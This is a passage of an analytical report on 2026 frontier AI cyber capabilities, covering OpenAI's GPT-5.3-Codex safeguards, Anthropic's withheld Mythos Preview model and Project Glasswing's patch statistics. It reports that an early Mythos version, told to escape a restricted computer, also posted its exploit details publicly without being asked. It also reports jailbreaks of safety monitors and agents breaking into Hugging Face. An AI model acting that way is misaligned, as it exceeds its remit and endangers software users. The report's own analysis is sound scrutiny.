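The reason to do so is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model really is High, M the cost of releasing such a model without the safeguards, and F the cost of restricting a model that doesn't need them. Precaution is the better choice when

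p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger would be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, precaution is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. OpenAI publishes no such figures, but the argument holds without exact ones. Clear proof that a model can automate serious attacks might come only from an actual attack, so a company that waited for proof could act too late.

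The rule also makes good use of tests that are easier than real life, because a model that can't get through an undefended simulated network is unlikely to get through a defended real one. CVE-Bench is a weaker screen, because a model could be poor at attacking websites but excellent at attacking operating systems.

The requirement to pass all three is a bigger gap, and it makes the canary rule less cautious than it first appears. Automated discovery and exploitation is enough for High under OpenAI's definition, but under the rule a model that excelled at it and was otherwise erratic could still miss the level. OpenAI responds that past attacks needed all three skills, but a human attacker could supply whichever one the model lacks.

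It also makes the label less informative. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post. The system card shows only that OpenAI's tests could no longer rule out the capabilities in the definition of High, but a reader of Altman's post would reasonably conclude that the model had them. Irregular accordingly describes High as a "conservative deployment posture", a phrase that refers to what the developer does.

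The High rating will then apply to almost every stronger model until one reaches Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, gets the same rating as a later model that completes them all. The ratings alone also suggest a sharp break between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex that Irregular did not find. This is no reason to wait for proof, but a developer could easily publish two judgements, one for the safeguards it applies and one for the capability it thinks it has demonstrated. OpenAI draws this distinction in the text of the card, but the one-word rating omits it.

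### The safeguards and the original Trusted Access

Once OpenAI treated the model as High, it needed adequate safeguards against misuse before release. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether it is dangerous.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses. About three in four of the responses it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

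OpenAI also paid testers to attack the monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that worked on all six sample requests. The company took this as evidence that a bypass requires a lot of effort, and did not delay the release. However, the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled testers needed less time, which is worrying because serious attackers are likely to be skilled.

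When the monitor detects suspicious activity, OpenAI can send the user's traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the replacement and predicts that rerouting will affect a very small share of traffic. GPT-5.2 was weaker in OpenAI's cyber range, where it solved 47% of scenarios. But in Irregular's tests it equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three groups of single tasks, scoring 100% on network attacks. If Irregular's comparison is right, switching models does little to slow an attacker who needs help with a narrow task.

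OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber the same day to spare defenders some of these restrictions. Anyone logged in to an account could use the model's advanced cyber skills by default, under monitoring. People who often made high-risk requests, such as scanning many systems or developing complex exploits, had to verify their identity to keep that access. Both companies and individuals could join. Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only tier.

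The permitted work included penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, taking malware apart, and testing whether security tools detect an attack. OpenAI still barred verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. It could warn those who kept asking for harmful help, or remove their access.

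Much of this depends on whether the target's owner has given permission, which an identity check can't show. Verification does make it easier to hold a user responsible afterwards, if the identity is real. OpenAI lists failures by its verification supplier and the return of banned users under new names among the remaining risks. Another risk is that an attacker could split a campaign into small requests that each look harmless.

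### Ten million dollars in credits

With the release, OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. It invited applications from teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI had started the programme in 2023 with $1 million, to be given out in $10,000 units.

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program was initially closer to a research fund. Applicants could receive cash as well as credits, and OpenAI gave priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. Suggested projects ranged from collecting training data to automatic patching and better scheduling of security updates, and offensive projects were not considered. In February 2026 the company redirected the programme to "large-scale deployment of our models", according to an update reproduced in Grantable's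 *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

The new commitment was nominally ten times as large, but the two sums aren't directly comparable because the new one contains no cash. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, since the company pays only for the computing it supplies.

On 16 April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first grant recipients, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. It does not state how much each received or report any vulnerabilities found or patches accepted. It also lists large banks and technology companies that had joined Trusted Access, which gave them access to models but not necessarily a grant.

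All four recipients are security specialists that already employ people who can check a model's findings, which partly solves the staffing problem that can leave credits unused. But the credits don't go directly to the organisations OpenAI says it is worried about, which have no security team on call. Those organisations benefit only if the specialists' work reaches them. Socket offers one route by using OpenAI's models to detect malicious open-source packages and block them before they get into its customers' code.

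According to Semgrep (2026), most security teams already have more findings than they can act on, and AI coding tools add to them by producing more code. More credits could make this worse if they only generate new findings. Credits are more useful to a team when they help it sort and fix its backlog. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which of these uses the $10 million has paid for.

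### The complaint under SB 53

Within days of the release, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of a High model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these in place, and had therefore also broken California's SB 53, which makes published frameworks binding.

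Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when strong cyber skills were combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in indirect tests and that its own experts agreed. OpenAI had given the same reading of the framework in the system card and promised to make it explicit in later versions of the framework.

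Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they wrote themselves and be honest about it.

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long would struggle to sabotage research or copy itself to another computer. Irregular's finding that the model lost its way in multi-stage attacks supports the claim that it lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI also writes in the system card that the range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that CAISI saw the model make progress over tens of hours.

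The company also conceded in the card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists this ability as a research area for which the company was still developing evaluations. On OpenAI's reading, whether a safeguard was required therefore depended on a capability that the company couldn't yet measure well. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to apply safeguards against misuse by outsiders, but treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to require them against misbehaviour by the model. It doesn't explain this difference, although the same argument for precaution applies equally to both.

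OpenAI did have some protection in place, having monitored its employees' use of such models for five months, though only after the fact. It accepted that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would require, but said the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. If critics are reading the framework correctly, this protection was not enough.

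Under California's frontier AI law, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but private parties cannot sue over non-compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the February release is publicly known.

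In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again asked whether the company had properly implemented the safeguards for internal use (Fortune, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The state sued under unfair-competition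 and public-nuisance law, so a court could decide the case without settling whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53.

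## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to withhold a model, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI first applied its High rating, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the main reason for withholding it. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, and only for security work.

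Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the decision in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did, but fear that attackers could gain more at first if developers release them carelessly. Anthropic therefore wanted defenders to start repairing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The model could also help people with little expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for ways to take over a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

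Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Its conclusions under that policy concern biological and chemical weapons, misalignment and automated research, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. The best-known case of a developer withholding a model over cyber risk was therefore voluntary, and no published threshold determined when the restriction should end.

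### From finding flaws to exploiting them

In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That imbalance favored defenders, but it largely disappeared with Mythos Preview.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a short description, one try at each of 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
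| Firefox 147: turning known crashes into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| About 1,000 open-source projects: worst crash on a five-level scale, one run at each of some 7,000 entry points | One crash at level 3, none higher | Ten at level 5, full control of what the program does next |

The Firefox test measures only exploitation, because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes. The model receives 50 groups of these crashes and must build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. Anthropic runs five trials per group, 250 in all. If the 181 successes come from those 250 trials, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.

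Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful Firefox exploits used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and it exploited four flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test environment also lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not take over a user's machine. Carlini and colleagues report that the model escaped sandboxes in other work, once by chaining four browser flaws.

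In another test, Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use them to gain full control of the machine, succeeding in more than half of its attempts. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Ordinary organisations often take weeks to install a fix, so an attacker with a similar model could exploit a known flaw before they do.

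Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for offensive cyber skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that's right, other developers' models will gain similar skills as they get better at programming, whether or not the developers want them to.

The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. It exploited the kernel only when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but not one on industrial equipment.

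During a test, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

To find zero-days, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated, and could run the program to test suspected flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

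The oldest flaw they found this way was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver confirms what has arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver confirm separate ranges of data, so that the sender resends only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps.

The code checked where each confirmed range ended but not where it began. This is normally harmless, but an attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The system then treated the range as starting both before a gap and after all the data confirmed so far, which should be impossible. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could reach such a machine over a network could crash it repeatedly.

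The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40 findings, each cost around $500, excluding the cost of human review.

A more serious find was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw let anyone on the internet take full control of some file servers. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit after a single request.

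### What outsiders could check

In its announcement, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities at that point, so Anthropic withheld the technical details of almost all of them, often withheld the name of the software too, and published nothing specific about its browser exploits.

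Outsiders could examine the few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, such as those in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. For others, Anthropic published a hash, a short string calculated from its report on the flaw. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, and changing the report changes the hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact report in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaw.

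Publishing hashes protects against a developer inventing its evidence afterwards, but the hashes prove very little until the report appears. Carlini and colleagues concede that the hashed files could be empty. The post contains only about fifteen hashes, compared with thousands of claimed flaws.

For the rest, Anthropic relied on a sample of 198 reports. Contractors who reviewed them agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic calculated that if that rate held for all the findings, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to its human reviewers first, so the sample was probably not random, and reviewers may confirm a smaller share of the less severe reports. In April, outsiders had good evidence for only a handful of flaws and had to rely on Anthropic's claims for most of the others.

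### Selected code and whole codebases

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether cheaper models could also find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, told eight small, cheap or open-weight models how it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments developers charge for.

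The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model identified the whole chain of errors and produced essentially the right fix, while another classified the code as robust. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security, and that most of the value lies in the system that chooses where a model looks and checks its results. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, which gives him a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it had already used a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws.

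Fort acknowledges that he tested models on selected code, and that this doesn't show they could find and exploit the flaw on their own. A model searching a whole codebase could also raise many false alarms. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags one in ten of the safe functions will produce 1,009 alarms, of which only about 1 in 100 will be real. A test that uses only faulty code can't detect this problem.

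Fort added such a test two days after the article appeared, because a reader had noticed that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. He gave six models the repaired code three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 attempts. Only one model was right every time. The error rate across a whole codebase would probably be lower, since recently repaired code probably looks more suspicious than ordinary safe code, but even a much lower rate would overwhelm the people who have to check the reports.

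Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the flaws when given entire files, the step that AISLE had skipped. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave each of five models eight attempts per file. None of the 40 attempts at the OpenBSD file produced a fully correct answer, and Opus 4.6 missed the flaw all eight times. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the faulty function, Opus 4.6 identified it as the problem every time but fully explained the flaw only once. Semgrep also objects that AISLE's prompts revealed far too much.

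Eight failures don't prove that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and if it is cheap enough to run, its owner can make more attempts. Semgrep also used what it calls naive prompting, whereas Anthropic's set-up let Mythos Preview run the program and test its guesses, so some of the difference in results may come from the tools. Neither company compared Mythos Preview directly with the other models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast.

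Later evidence somewhat strengthens AISLE's case. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that after Anthropic had finished scanning FreeBSD, AISLE searched the whole codebase and found three more vulnerabilities, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. This doesn't show that AISLE would have found the 17-year-old flaw. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight model that found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that Mythos had reported first. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, that is the cost of a single success, and the researchers knew there was a flaw to find.

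The two sides disagree less about finding flaws than the headlines suggested. Anthropic itself told defenders that they could probably find many hundreds of flaws with models already on sale. It claimed a much bigger lead for Mythos Preview in exploiting flaws, and the sceptics have less evidence against that claim. The models Fort tested could explain how to attack FreeBSD, but none proposed splitting an oversized attack across several requests, as Mythos Preview did. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview stands apart in this kind of step. Tools might have narrowed the gap, but he didn't give the other models any. Another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

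This makes the restriction easier to justify. Defenders without access could still find many flaws using cheaper models, while the restriction denied attackers help with writing exploits, the task cheaper models did worst. The argument is weaker for skilled attackers, who can write their own exploits once they know where the flaw is.

The announcement also served as marketing. Anthropic described its product as too capable to sell safely, when few people could check. Machine Herald (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the approach as fear-based marketing, and that days later OpenAI began giving its own cyber model to a small group of vetted teams. Altman had a competitor's reasons to criticize Anthropic. The OpenBSD flaw is real despite Anthropic's commercial interest, but that interest is a good reason to give less weight to claims that nobody could check, such as the total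 number of critical flaws.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but that it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. It did so on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It released the same underlying model to a small group of trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. AWS (2026) told customers that Mythos 5 was for those who already had access to Mythos Preview.

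Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering questions about cybersecurity, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material, and would need a much better jailbreak to get real help with an attack. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

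This margin hinders defenders outside the trusted group. *Code-Augur* says that Fable 5's guardrails prevent any use of it for security research, and gives this as one reason to build on other models. Anthropic still limited access to the strongest cyber skills to customers it trusted, and kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no specific details.

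As far as Anthropic could establish, the reason was cyber risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is close to the argument AISLE made against Anthropic in April. The same caution applies, because a weaker model's success on a known flaw is weak evidence of what it could find unaided. Anthropic's case is stronger than AISLE's, though, because it only had to show that this jailbreak gave an attacker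 nothing new, not that weaker models were as good as Fable 5 in general.

The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. It says government testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, but other defenders in the trusted group were still waiting at the end of the month.

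Anthropic then proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Without an agreed scale, there was no standard the government could use to decide whether a jailbreak justified a recall, or the developer could use to contest that decision.

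### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners only. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limit, connects the request with talks on putting an executive order on cyber risk into practice, and says OpenAI told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report a stricter condition, that customers had to get government clearance first. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20.

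TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that the request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. OpenAI agreed to the request as the quickest way to a general release, which it planned for the following weeks. But it argued that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well.

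OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. But OpenAI says Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench benchmark while producing about a third as much text. If the benchmark is representative, the defenders Anthropic had chosen in April had less than three months before a rival's model caught up with Mythos Preview.

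## Project Glasswing and what its credits produced

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with defenders through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the whole group and a much smaller sum in cash to open-source organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

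### The terms

The credits were meant to cover substantial use during the preview period. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000, so $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches at that price. The $100 million is a maximum, and Anthropic did not state in its May progress report or its June expansion notice how much participants had used.

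The work permitted to participants included searching their own code and trying to break into their own systems. They would share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able". The published terms set no target for findings or fixes and don't require participants to publish results. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities had a fix it could disclose.

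At first, participants were also limited in what they could tell outsiders. Anthropic told Reuters that partners had asked for confidentiality protections and signed agreements containing them (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). In May, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the terms amid such pressure. Partners could then share findings with other companies, governments, the press and the public.

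On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the membership. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of the new members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

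Reports differ on whether the expansion included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, ENISA was apparently still negotiating its terms. Either way, the agency seems to have waited about eight weeks for access that large American companies had from the start.

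### What participants found

Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. By then, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic does not say who rated the severity of the 10,000 flaws or how many the partners had fixed.

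Mozilla, which Anthropic lists among the outside testers, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the most useful figure because it counts completed fixes, and most of them probably reached users quickly, since browsers normally update themselves. However, the model may not account for the whole increase, because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

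Palo Alto Networks' latest release included over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to "continue trending larger for some time", but Anthropic gives no count for Microsoft and no result for the Linux Foundation. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which a count of vulnerabilities would not include. Anthropic is the public source for all these results, and it chose which ones to mention.

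They are also the best evidence of what the credits bought. Anthropic publishes far more detail about open-source software, but, as SecurityWeek points out, it did much of that scanning itself. The open-source figures show what happens to a flaw after the model reports it, but not whether giving participants $100 million in credits was a good use of the money.

### From findings to patches

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them (27%) as high or critical severity. Anthropic tracks their progress on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives totals for 2 November that include other Claude models and all severity levels.

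| Stage | 22 May, rated high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (28% of candidates) | 6,376 (17% of candidates) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (91% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94% of those reviewed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62% of those reviewed) | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 (71% of those reported) |
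| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The November column includes minor flaws and many recent reports, so the fall from 14% to 12% doesn't mean that maintainers became slower. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send findings without review, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November went to them directly, so the reported flaws are not all among the confirmed ones.

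Six outside security firms did most of the reviewing. They reproduced each flaw, rated its severity again and wrote a report for the maintainer. In May, they or Anthropic found that 9% of the reviewed findings that the model had rated serious were false, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had claimed. Anthropic applied the 62% confirmed as serious to all 6,202 findings with that rating and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Like the company's similar estimate in April, this assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be real and serious as the reviewed ones.

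According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), findings "confirmed as real" include flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach. A finding can therefore count as a success for the model even if it makes nobody safer.

By November, the outside firms had given 88% of the 1,868 findings in the comparison the same severity rating as Claude. They rated 96% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical at one of those two levels, compared with 69% of the confirmed findings in May. Selection probably explains much of the increase. As in April, Anthropic puts serious findings first, and the comparison leaves out those it doesn't plan to report, so findings that the firms downgraded are less likely to appear. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical"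 ratings.

Maintainers, who know best how people use their software, judged the findings less severe than Claude did. A researcher at VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the programme since April, compared the two sets of ratings in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

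### Why so few patches?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures. He noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

Timing is part of the explanation. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and in May many reports still had much of that period left. Release schedules add to the delay. If a project issues a new version every three months and reports arrive evenly over that time, even a fix written the same day waits six weeks on average for the next release. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search for the patch.

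The company also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This figure is probably too low, because the patch time is known only for flaws that have already been patched, and the slowest cases will not be counted until months later.

Timing explains less of the later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports on 22 May, and 90 days had passed for all of them by 20 August. In early September, the dashboard listed 421 patches. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by May, only 26% of the May reports had led to a known patch. The rate for real flaws may be higher, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports by then without checking them, and some were probably wrong.

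The other cause is overload, which Anthropic acknowledged from the start. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, Anthropic also had a backlog. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report others. Between early September and early November, the models produced 11,813 new candidates and the dashboard gained 208 patches, or about 57 candidates per patch.

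VulnCheck gives a much lower count. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity writes that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. He calls the numbers damning. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats 217 as the number of fixed vulnerabilities and reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment.

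The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the truth. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public CVE vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic, and such entries usually accompany a fix. The ledger also hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, so it may still list some patched flaws as only reported. But Anthropic doesn't explain the gap on either page, although Garrity pointed out a similar one in September. Outsiders also can't check most of the 629.

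Garrity also divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which makes the programme look worse than it is. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before human review, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed 1.7% of candidates but 12% of reported flaws. The first percentage fairly measures how far discovery has outpaced repair, but only the second is much help in judging maintainers.

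Garrity's better argument is that other people may find the same flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. He cites the more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates, but Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. The clearer evidence is that 18 of the published flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be finding them too.

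Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. Anthropic will publish sooner if a patch is released sooner. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can find these flaws quickly, but they don't increase maintainers' capacity to fix them. If patching doesn't speed up, more flaws will become public before there is a fix.

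### Sending findings without review

In October, Anthropic started offering the unreviewed findings more widely. By then, it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new OSS Scanner examines open-source projects for free and sends the results directly to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

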